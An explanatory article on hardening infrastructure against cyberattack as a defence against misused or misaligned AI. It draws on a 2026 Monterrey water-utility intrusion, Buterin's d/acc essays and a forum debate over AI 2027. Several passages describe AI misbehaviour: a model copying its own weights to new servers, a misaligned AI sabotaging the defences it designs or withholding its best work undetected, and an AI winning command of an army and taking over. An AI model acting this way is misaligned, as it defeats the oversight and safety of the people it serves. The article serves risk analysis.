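# Hardening infrastructure against cyberattack as a hedge against misaligned or misused AI

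## What hardening is and which dangers it is meant to reduce

Hardening means making computer systems and the services that depend on them harder to break into, less damaged by a break-in and quicker to recover. Banks, utilities and hospitals have long done this because criminals and foreign governments attack them. In the 2020s, some researchers who worry about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) began to argue for more hardening. They argue that it would reduce the damage if a person used an AI system to do harm, or if an AI system came to pursue harmful aims that nobody meant it to have. Others who share this worry think the worst outcomes could happen however well hardened computers were, and that effort should go into making AI itself less dangerous.

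Much of the argument concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, finance, communications and hospitals. A water utility is a good example for explaining the terms, because the consequences of tampering with its computers are easy to picture.

### A break-in at a water utility

A typical water utility runs two sets of computers. Office staff use one set for email and billing. The other set consists of small industrial computers at the treatment plant and water towers, which start pumps, open valves and read the pressure in the pipes. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computers that control physical equipment. The two sets are often connected so that managers can check the pumps from their desks.

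Suppose an intruder wants to reach those pumps and starts with the office. The program that lets staff log in from home contains a flaw, a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The intruder also needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. If the program's maker knows about the flaw, it can issue a patch, a software change that removes it, but the patch protects the utility only once somebody there installs it. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, or has not yet fixed, is a zero-day, and even a diligent utility has no patch to install for it. The intruder could also try other ways in, such as a supplier's maintenance connection or a forgotten server. All the points at which an attacker could try to get into a system make up its attack surface.

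An intrusion in Mexico followed this path almost to the end. In January 2026 someone got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, using commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. According to *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, the intruder showed no real knowledge of operational technology. The Anthropic model, without being asked to, identified a server that linked the office to the control systems. An automated attempt to guess the password then failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the operational technology. The techniques were all publicly known, but the AI made the work faster and supplied expertise that the intruder lacked.

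Attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 targeted industrial controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, so they did not need to go through office computers. The trade publication SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers targeted that month, most commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists effects including flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

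### Four kinds of hardening

Removing flaws is the kind of hardening most people think of first. Software makers look for mistakes and patch them, or rewrite old programs in languages that make common mistakes impossible. For the utility, this closes the hole in the login program if someone finds it before the intruder does.

Reducing what an attacker can reach works even when flaws remain. The utility can take its controllers off the public internet, shut down the forgotten server and require a second proof of identity at login. The first step would have kept the July attackers from reaching any flaws in the controllers.

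A utility can also limit what an intruder can do after breaking in. It can separate the pumps from the office network, so that a stolen office password gives no access to plant equipment, and give each account only the permissions its user needs. The FBI noted that the harm in July depended partly on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it.

The remaining kind of hardening is quick recovery. A utility that keeps offline copies of its software can rebuild its computers, and one whose staff can still work the valves by hand can keep water flowing in the meantime. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. The FBI said the severity of an attack depended partly on whether a utility could make that switch.

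The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, sorts such measures slightly differently. Some resist a shock, some absorb it, some help with recovery and some adapt society before the next one, for instance by requiring victims to report incidents. The report found little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures work against harm from AI in particular. The general case for backups and separate networks is based on experience with human attackers.

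### Two dangers and a long scale of harm

In the study of accidents, a hazard is a source of danger. The two hazards that matter here are people misusing AI to pursue their own harmful aims and misaligned AI causing damage in pursuit of its own.

In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. The Monterrey intrusion was misuse because a person chose the victims, though the models did much of the work. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a toy example of how such aims can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to fetch the coin, and during training the two behaviours had looked identical. This is harmless in a game, but the fear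 is that a far more capable system might acquire a mistaken aim in a similar way, hide the fact and resist attempts to switch it off.

Bengio and colleagues call severe cases of this sort loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this requires a system that has the abilities to undermine control, tends to use them that way, and is deployed where it has or can gain the opportunity. Hardening mostly affects the opportunity, since a system that cannot break into other computers has fewer places to copy itself to and fewer machines to command. In one laboratory study they cite, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance.

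Misuse and misalignment can overlap, because a person might deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control. The difference still matters to a defender. A criminal who wants money may give up on a well-defended utility and attack one in another town, while a misaligned system might not need to break in at all if its owner has already given it a login and a task.

The possible harms range from minor disruption to human extinction. The water attacks of July 2026 were near the low end. They disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). CISA judged that none of that month's attacks had caused significant disruption, though some people had to boil their water. More serious attacks include the destructive program NotPetya, which did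 damage estimated at more than ten billion dollars, and a 2021 attack that shut a major American oil pipeline for several days and set off panic buying of petrol. A long failure of power or water across a whole region would be worse still and would kill people. In most of the debate over AI, catastrophe means mass death on a global scale or lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether AI could plausibly cause such a catastrophe. That debate is largely about the most severe harms, but practical experience with hardening comes only from less severe ones.

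### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a compact way to see what hardening changes. They take a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common the source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them when they do. In the example of a car crash, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The multiplication sign only indicates that the terms interact in the equation, which isn't meant for calculating a numerical answer.

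Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the right-hand side by a further term, the ability to cope, which covers response and recovery. For a water utility, this includes a crew that can work the valves by hand. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and dividing by zero makes the risk infinite. The infinite value is more a way to show that the harm is permanent than a calculated result. Quick recovery is very useful in an ordinary outage, but it can help against permanent harm only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into one that nobody can undo.

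Most hardening fits the formula. Taking controllers off the internet lowers exposure, removing flaws and isolating the pumps lower vulnerability, and backups raise the ability to cope. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, aims to reduce the hazard. So do measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse to help with attacks.

The fit is imperfect because Hendrycks and Mazeika place computer defence under what they call systemic safety, which they say can lower all three terms. One reason is that a company that secures its own computers makes it harder for outsiders to steal and spread a dangerous model, which keeps the hazard itself rarer. Another is that fewer adversaries attempt an attack when it takes more resources.

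The equation also helps explain why some people expect AI to increase a risk that has stayed low for years. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman from around early 2024, argues that the main reason infrastructure seldom fails under attack is that capable attackers, most of them states, hold back. Newman calls this a "cyberattack overhang". In the equation's terms, vulnerability has long been high, but a low hazard has kept the risk down. AI that gives the same capabilities to people with less to lose would raise the hazard without changing the vulnerability.

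Hendrycks and Mazeika widen the case for hardening considerably by rejecting as simplistic the demand that every piece of safety work reduce a risk directly. They argue that accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause. Diffuse factors contribute, such as an organisation's attitude to safety, the cost of safety features and the pressure to beat a rival, and work that improves these factors can lower risk without fixing any specific failure. Their case for computer defence rests partly on such indirect effects. They argue that better defences make cyberattacks less tempting, and that fewer cyberattacks mean less friction between great powers, which then have less reason to rush into AI weapons or other unprecedented weapons. Each step is plausible, but the chain is long, Hendrycks and Mazeika don't estimate the size of any effect in it, and an argument of this form could recommend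 almost anything that reduces international tension. They also grant that none of the research areas they list decisively solves the problem of AI weapons.

### From research topic to public programme

Computer defence was already part of the AI safety literature by 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) listed patching insecure code and detecting cyberattacks as projects for machine learning researchers. Its reasons were that AI systems run alongside insecure software and that AI might change how people attack it.

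A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems on a scale of one to three, though they called the ratings rough. They gave computer defence two for importance and each of the four alignment problems three. Computer defence also got three for neglect, and it was the only problem to get three for tractability, the progress one could expect from extra effort. Much of the later dispute follows the same pattern, with hardening seen as less important than alignment but easier to make progress on.

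The idea then spread beyond machine learning research. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies faster than ones that help attackers. In 2024 Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued for societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. These proposals became somewhat more urgent in 2026 because AI models were finding software flaws in large numbers, and a model that finds a flaw for a defender can find the same one for an attacker.

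### How far does the probability of catastrophe fall?

Hardening can be well worth its cost and still do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Halving the number of water outages, for example, would benefit towns but might hardly change the probability of human extinction. People who worry about AI disagree about how much a given amount of hardening would lower that probability, compared with the same effort directed at misaligned or misused AI itself.

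To illustrate how the benefit of hardening could be estimated, suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, half of that probability comes from scenarios in which the AI system or its user must break into computers, and hardening blocks a fifth of those attempts. The probability then falls by one percentage point, to 9%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that an attacker who fails on one route does not take another.

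Cutting the probability of a global catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be a large achievement for any single programme, but it would leave nine-tenths of the danger in place. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure safety in "nines of reliability", a scale on which a 90% chance of avoiding failure is one nine and a 99% chance is two. The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of avoiding failure. The cut from 10% to 9% adds about a twentieth of a nine, whereas a cut from 10% to 1% would add a full nine.

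Nobody has measured the quantities in that sum, and even a country's defences are hard to assess. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how well a society could withstand harm from AI, using indicators such as its reliance on digital services and how widely its organisations install patches. When they applied the method to Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also had no agreed standard of adequate resilience, so they could list weaknesses but not judge whether Australia was ready.

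## The case for hardening

Advocates of hardening argue that a society can make itself less vulnerable and that AI will make this easier, but they rarely estimate how much hardening would lower the probability of catastrophe. Vitalik Buterin makes this case most fully, in three essays that take seriously the fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Other writers recommend much the same work because they expect capable AI to spread no matter what governments do, and some of them do not assume that superintelligence is coming.

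### Speeding up protection

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that technology has done people enormous good, but that some kinds do so much more reliably than others. He wanted people to choose deliberately which kinds to speed up, because he thought people seeking profit would not pick the right ones. He chose defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in which the "d" also stands for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

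The political half of the idea comes from Buterin's distrust of plans that give a small group great power in the hope that the group will use it well. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with most of its power spread among small provinces. Secure computers would help in a similar way, because governments have less reason to read everyone's messages to catch hackers if the hackers can't get in.

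Buterin conceded that computer security was in a terrible state, but thought people underrated the progress. Anyone able to break into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of that money had gone unstolen for over a decade. This is decent evidence that careful security can withstand attackers with a huge incentive. It is weaker evidence that a water utility could do the same, because utilities run old equipment and their managers don't lose their own money when someone breaks in.

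The essay also covered defences against disease and misinformation, and sturdier physical infrastructure such as satellite internet, which had kept Ukraine connected during the war. Buterin admitted that none of this yet dealt with superintelligent AI, and he extended the argument to cover it over the next two years.

### Why the long run might favour defenders

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Buterin asked listeners to imagine that everybody had a perfect program for finding flaws in software. An attacker could run it on any software a company had published, but the company could run it earlier, as one of the automatic checks its code must pass before release, and fix whatever it found. The defender would win because the published code would have no flaws left for the attacker to find.

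The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that computing might differ from biology here because programmers can change software almost without limit, whereas nobody can rewrite the human body after discovering a new way to infect it. A machine that finds a software flaw can therefore often help to remove it straight away.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that fixing computer security would cripple every scenario in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity by hacking. His argument doesn't establish how many of the dangerous scenarios depend on hacking.

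Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He called the "endgame" of computer security very favourable to defence, though he granted that many experts in the field were gloomier. Part of his evidence was a fall in errors per thousand lines of code among programs written with the best security techniques. This isn't strong evidence, since the figures came from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile. The error rate can also fall while the total number of errors rises. If programmers make half as many errors per line but write three times as many lines, they make 50% more errors in all.

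Buterin largely accepts this for ordinary software, where he expects companies to use better tools to write more code rather than safer code. He also expects flaws to survive wherever people struggle to say exactly what a program should do. He argues that neither problem affects the question that matters: "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?" (Root access is complete control of a computer.) He may dismiss the second problem too quickly. A pump controller should obey the operator and refuse an intruder, but if an intruder steals the operator's password and sends the same commands the operator would, even flawless code will carry them out.

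Buterin has a further argument for readers who find all this too hopeful. People who fear superintelligence imagine millions of copies of an AI, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person. If such a system could not write secure code for the few programs that matter most, he says, then it is much less powerful than they suppose. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it shows only that superintelligence could write secure code. Somebody would still have to get it working for the defenders in time.

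The argument most needs defenders to have comparable AI in the short term, when Buterin says an attacker who alone had a superintelligent flaw-finder would find plenty of flaws. It also matters whether the checks he imagines come before the attacks, because software already running in power stations never went through them. In May 2026 he put more weight on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* (2026) describes his suggested design, a small and highly secure core surrounded by less important parts that run in isolation.

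### AI 2027 and the attack that might fail

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027 and humanity's survival depends on whether the United States then slows down to make its AI safe. In the ending where the United States races China instead, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen engineered diseases.

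Buterin set aside whether AI would advance that fast. He objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, although even the bad ending has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters and virus detectors.

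Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he rounds to 10- to 20-fold and thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place. Still, the calculation shows why he favours using several partial defences at once.

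He claims that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. He does not claim that people would win such a war, which he says would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did.

A little algebra shows what this deterrence requires. Suppose the AI values its present position at V, complete victory at W and a failed attack at F, and that p is its chance of complete victory. Attacking is worth it only if

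p > (V − F) / (W − F)

If the AI values victory at 100, failure at 0 and its present position at 80, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that lower that chance from 95% to 70% would then prevent the attack, even though they would probably fail if it came. If the AI values its present position at only 10, the same defences would not deter it, because it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 10%.

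The deterrence argument best suits an AI that is doing well and has a lot to lose, rather than one that expects its developers to shut it down next week. Deterrence also doesn't work if a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI, which may be true of untraceable hacking. The AI must also know that the defences are good, and it might respond by waiting until it is stronger. Buterin does not work through these cases. Still, even if deterrence works in only some of them, hardening could prevent attacks that it could not have defeated, and counting only blocked attempts would leave out this benefit.

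Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work:

- Local authorities must run the world's physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- It must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks local control depends on whether governments choose locally developed and open-source technology or all rely on one supplier. On information, he suggests giving people AI assistants loyal only to them, starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions.

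The rest of the plan therefore depends on computer security. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with biological weapons, and hardened computers would not stop a biological virus. But the virus detectors, air filters and vaccine factories all run on software, and an AI that could switch them off everywhere in one night would face no effective defence.

### Armour for the sheep

Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep", by making potential victims harder to attack, rather than "hunt down all the wolves", by finding every dangerous actor before it strikes. In the extreme, the second approach requires one dominant power to watch everyone. He objects that rival states would never accept this, and that a powerful AI could seize the surveillance system and use it against the people it was supposed to protect. Protections such as air filters and correctly written login programs are harder to misuse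 because they would do little to help anyone conquer others.

Hardening also protects against unidentified attackers. Buterin's *d/acc* (January 2025), the sequel to the first essay, describes the aim as technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Fixing a flaw in a login program stops criminals, foreign armies and misaligned AIs alike from exploiting it. For a government unsure which of these to fear, this is perhaps the best practical argument for hardening. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules.

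The sequel also answers the criticism that Buterin found most persuasive. People in AI safety had told him that defensive technology would be a fine plan with fifty years to spare, but that superintelligence might be six years away. He agreed that this would call for more than building defences, and made two proposals. One was to make the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over legally liable if the AI uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give owners everywhere a reason to secure their machines. But a small utility that can't afford good security couldn't afford the damages either, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to award them.

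Buterin's other proposal was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies sign their approval each week. Buterin described liability and the hardware pause as stopgaps that would allow more time for the defences, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

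Buterin therefore sees hardening as a complement to work on AI itself. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he says that slowing down superintelligent AI is still good, and that ten years of warning would be safer than three, and thirty years safer still. He also considers alignment work good, except where it ends up making AI more capable. He disagrees with people who regard a well-behaved leading AI as the only protection worth having.

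### How far behind can the defenders be?

Buterin's position depends on the runner-up staying fairly close to the leader, as he has said repeatedly. He writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that the ratios between AIs stay the same if they all improve exponentially, but that if improvement is faster than exponential, a small lead widens and a single sudden discovery could let one developer take over everything.

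Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, so the leader is 10% ahead. If both grow by the same percentage each year, the lead stays at 10%. But suppose instead that each grows in proportion to the square of its capability (dx/dt = x²), because a more capable AI is better at improving itself. By time 0.9, the leader has reached 110 and its rival 10, making the leader eleven times as capable. Nobody knows which equation is closer to the truth, and probably neither is very close. But the defensive AI that Buterin relies on would be nearly as capable as the attacker in the first case and far behind in the second.

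Ethereum's developers try to stop any one program from dominating the network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that this took deliberate effort, because many markets drift towards monopoly on their own. The experience made him fear that, among AIs that improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

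Vitalik Buterin's remedy is to spread AI capabilities more widely without speeding up the most advanced systems. He was still arguing for this in December 2026, against Scott Alexander's "Plan C", in which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead over its rivals. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he proposed open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight instead. A critic can accept that defenders need good AI and still doubt that they will use it in time. In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to hopes for defensive AI in general, saying that people rarely build defences before a disaster or even after the first one.

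### Adapting to AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) begins its case for adaptation with the falling cost of training AI models, so the case doesn't depend on any view about a race between superintelligences. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule about models above a fixed level of capability therefore covers more developers every year, and might one day cover private individuals.

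Safeguards on the models have gaps as well. Some developers release models without any, small teams can cheaply strip them from a model whose weights they hold, and thieves can steal weights. Restrictions also hinder good uses. The online essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that the skills that help an attacker find flaws also help companies that sell cyber defence.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three, through steps they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

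In one of their examples, a terrorist group, which may fear retaliation less than a state does, uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Avoidance means making the attack harder or riskier to attempt, through better detection of intruders already inside systems and international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence means making the attack fail if the group attempts it anyway. Defenders use AI to find and patch flaws, and organisations warn each other about threats they see. Remedy covers what happens if the attack succeeds and the power goes out. Hospitals switch to backup generators, engineers follow a rehearsed plan to restart the grid, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

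Only some of these measures need good AI. A hospital's backup generator works the same way however capable the attacker who cut the mains power, provided the attacker can't reach the generator too. Police cooperation depends more on willing governments than on good software. Patching flaws does depend on AI, and Bernardi and colleagues hope defenders will be ahead of attackers there. Widely available models may lag behind the best ones, so governments should encourage companies to put their best models to defensive use first.

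That hope is in tension with Buterin's, because he wants to narrow the gap between the leading AI and everyone else's, while Bernardi and colleagues want defenders to exploit it. They have different attackers in mind. A defender with a better model has the advantage over terrorists using a freely available one. But defenders would have no better model to use against a misaligned AI that is itself the most capable system in the world, or against a thief who has stolen that system. Releasing strong models to everyone would help against the misaligned AI or the thief, but it would make the danger from terrorists worse.

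Hardening also has a smaller role in the framework when the danger is loss of control. In Bernardi and colleagues' example, companies, governments and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, and no one breaks into any systems. The suggested responses include limits on automation, human approval for important decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is usually called alignment. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely any of their examples are or how well the measures would work.

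They compare their proposal to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build for a warmer world. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison supports spending something on both prevention and adaptation. It doesn't show how to divide the money for AI, because some AI catastrophes might leave nobody to adapt, whereas a sea wall still works if the sea rises a little more than expected.

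### Resilience without superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for hardening from the opposite starting point to Buterin's. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every human and organisational obstacle to change. Critics who assume this naturally conclude that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe.

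Kapoor and colleagues prefer a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, which they call the most neglected part. A central reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A developer that aligns its own model does not stop criminals from using another developer's model.

They cite their own test as evidence that AI can't yet do research on its own, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, since such results go out of date quickly. If AI agents did well in a later test, the case for resilience would still hold, because widely available AI would then be more dangerous, but there would be less reason to be confident that society has time to adapt.

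Advocates of hardening have also kept their political demands modest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for improving resilience without measures such as restricting which models companies may release. This could make hardening easier to agree on than a pause in AI development, because legislators who dismiss the risk of extinction may still want to keep hospitals running.

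This argument relies less than the others on defenders having an AI to match a superintelligence, because it doesn't assume they will face one. But it does need them to use the AI they can get. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, observes that where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations adopt AI decades after its invention, partly for good reasons. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The same caution could hold back defence. A hospital that takes years to trust an AI with diagnoses may take just as long to let one rewrite its software, while a criminal gang has no such reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why institutions need reform as much as they need better tools.

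## The case for reducing the hazard first

Some people who fear superintelligence doubt that hardening would change the outcome much, because they think the outcome depends mainly on the goals and power of the most capable AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers when a society can do either. But he points out that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the world might cope with some misaligned AI systems provided that the most powerful ones at any given time are aligned.

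Kokotajlo made this argument in July 2025, when he reposted Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. Other researchers joined the discussion, titled *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and some defended parts of Buterin's case.

### The route nobody closed

Buterin had argued that people could blunt each of the weapons the AI has in the story. The AI researcher Abram Demski objected that a misaligned superintelligence would choose its own method of attack, probably a better one than any human could write into a scenario. Finding flaws in one plan therefore gives little reassurance about the plan the AI would actually use.

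The argument resembles that of a weak chess player who is confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will do it. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player, and advocates of hardening could say that they are similarly trying to remove some of an attacker's advantages.

Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. He suspected that real events would be messier than his story, more like a war than a single clean strike. But he still expected people to lose if the first superintelligence was misaligned and had won the trust of its developer and the US government. By then, he thought, it would be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

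An online essay, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, states the worry about unclosed routes as the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, good defences everywhere else don't help. The essay's example is an AI that escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

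The theorem is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about which domains are sufficient for a takeover. If hacking alone or persuasion alone would be enough, defenders have to block both. If a takeover requires hacking, persuasion and control of factories together, blocking any one of them would stop it. The essay's own example needs several steps, including an escape and a break in human judgement, so defenders may be able to stop even a short route at more than one point.

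Nobody has settled whether humanity would lose a conflict with a misaligned AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open. Even *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page on the book's website headed "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter or contain a superintelligence as "dicey", a milder claim than the heading.

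### Defences that the attacker designs

Demski's other objection is harder to answer by adding more defences. In *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all allied, so the advanced protections Buterin hopes for would have to come from them. They could fail to invent a protection that would block a takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Viliam, another participant, imagined an AI that designs a deadly virus and then sells air filters that stop every virus except that one. An AI that writes security software could leave a similar gap.

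The same problem affects the personal AI assistants that Buterin wants people to have as protection against manipulation. Kokotajlo replied that in the ending where humanity dies, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's loyalty. An AI only somewhat smarter than people might struggle to stop them from discovering how.

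Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, doubted that an AI could withhold its best work undetected. If it failed to produce an idea it should have had, its developers might notice and train the behaviour away, perhaps removing the misalignment as well. He suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage.

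Kokotajlo expected a misaligned AI to pass such a test. It could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether the omissions were evidence of misalignment. He compared this with OpenAI, which could be doing more to prevent a few people from gaining too much power through AI. That doesn't prove bad intentions, because people disagree about what a well-meaning company would do.

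The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison underestimated the developers' influence. He thought that if everyone at the company wanted defensive work done, their influence over the AI would be more like that of the US government and most of civil society together over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different from the situation he had been picturing, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees didn't.

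Davidson's test would probably catch a missing project more easily than a hidden mistake in a finished one. It also works only if human experts can think of the missing idea, which becomes less likely as the AI's lead over them grows. The sabotage argument is therefore strong for defences that only a superintelligence could build, and for those alignment has to come first. It is much weaker for defences that people put in place earlier. A water utility that disconnects its pumps from the internet in 2026 doesn't have to trust an AI that appears in 2030. If anything, the argument is a reason to harden early and to prefer measures that people can check for themselves.

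### A six-month lead and a bigger army

Suppose one company has a friendly superintelligence, but a misaligned one is ahead of it. Kokotajlo thought a gap of six months would probably be too large. The leading AI might come up with an attack that its rival hadn't thought of, or sabotage the rival's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months, which would leave it too far behind to protect anyone.

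Davidson replied that a six-month lag might not matter much, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. If the misaligned AI needed three years to build enough factories and robots, a friendly AI six months behind would reach the attacker's starting level with two and a half years left to respond. But if hacking alone could achieve a takeover overnight, the friendly AI would arrive far too late. Hardening could therefore make a trailing friendly AI more useful by closing the fast routes to takeover.

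Davidson also saw an argument here against merging AI companies into one project, since the world would be safer if even one of several laboratories solved alignment. Kokotajlo also dislikes the idea of a single dominant AI, but he thinks attack generally beats defence in AI. He would rather have countries govern AI development together.

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory by the AI. His most concrete objection was that a country such as France might make its power grid and networks proof against superintelligent hacking and still have to fight a vast force of robots and drones. In the scenario, the AI can draw on the output of both the United States and China, whose economies have grown far larger than any other during an industrial boom.

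Finnveden suggested that governments could have different companies supply the AI for different military units, so that no one system commanded everything. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected it to refuse, because the arrangement would slow the country down in its race with China, its leaders would already believe that their AI was aligned, and the AI would be very good at lobbying. In this scenario the government willingly gives the AI command of the army, without any break-in, so better passwords and patches would do little to prevent it.

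### Would misaligned systems work together?

Having several companies and several military AI systems helps only if the systems don't turn against people together. Finnveden regarded this as the more fundamental problem. Systems with completely separate histories might all end up misaligned, and they could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Demski worried that even hundreds of companies would train their AI with similar methods and data, and so might produce systems that behave alike.

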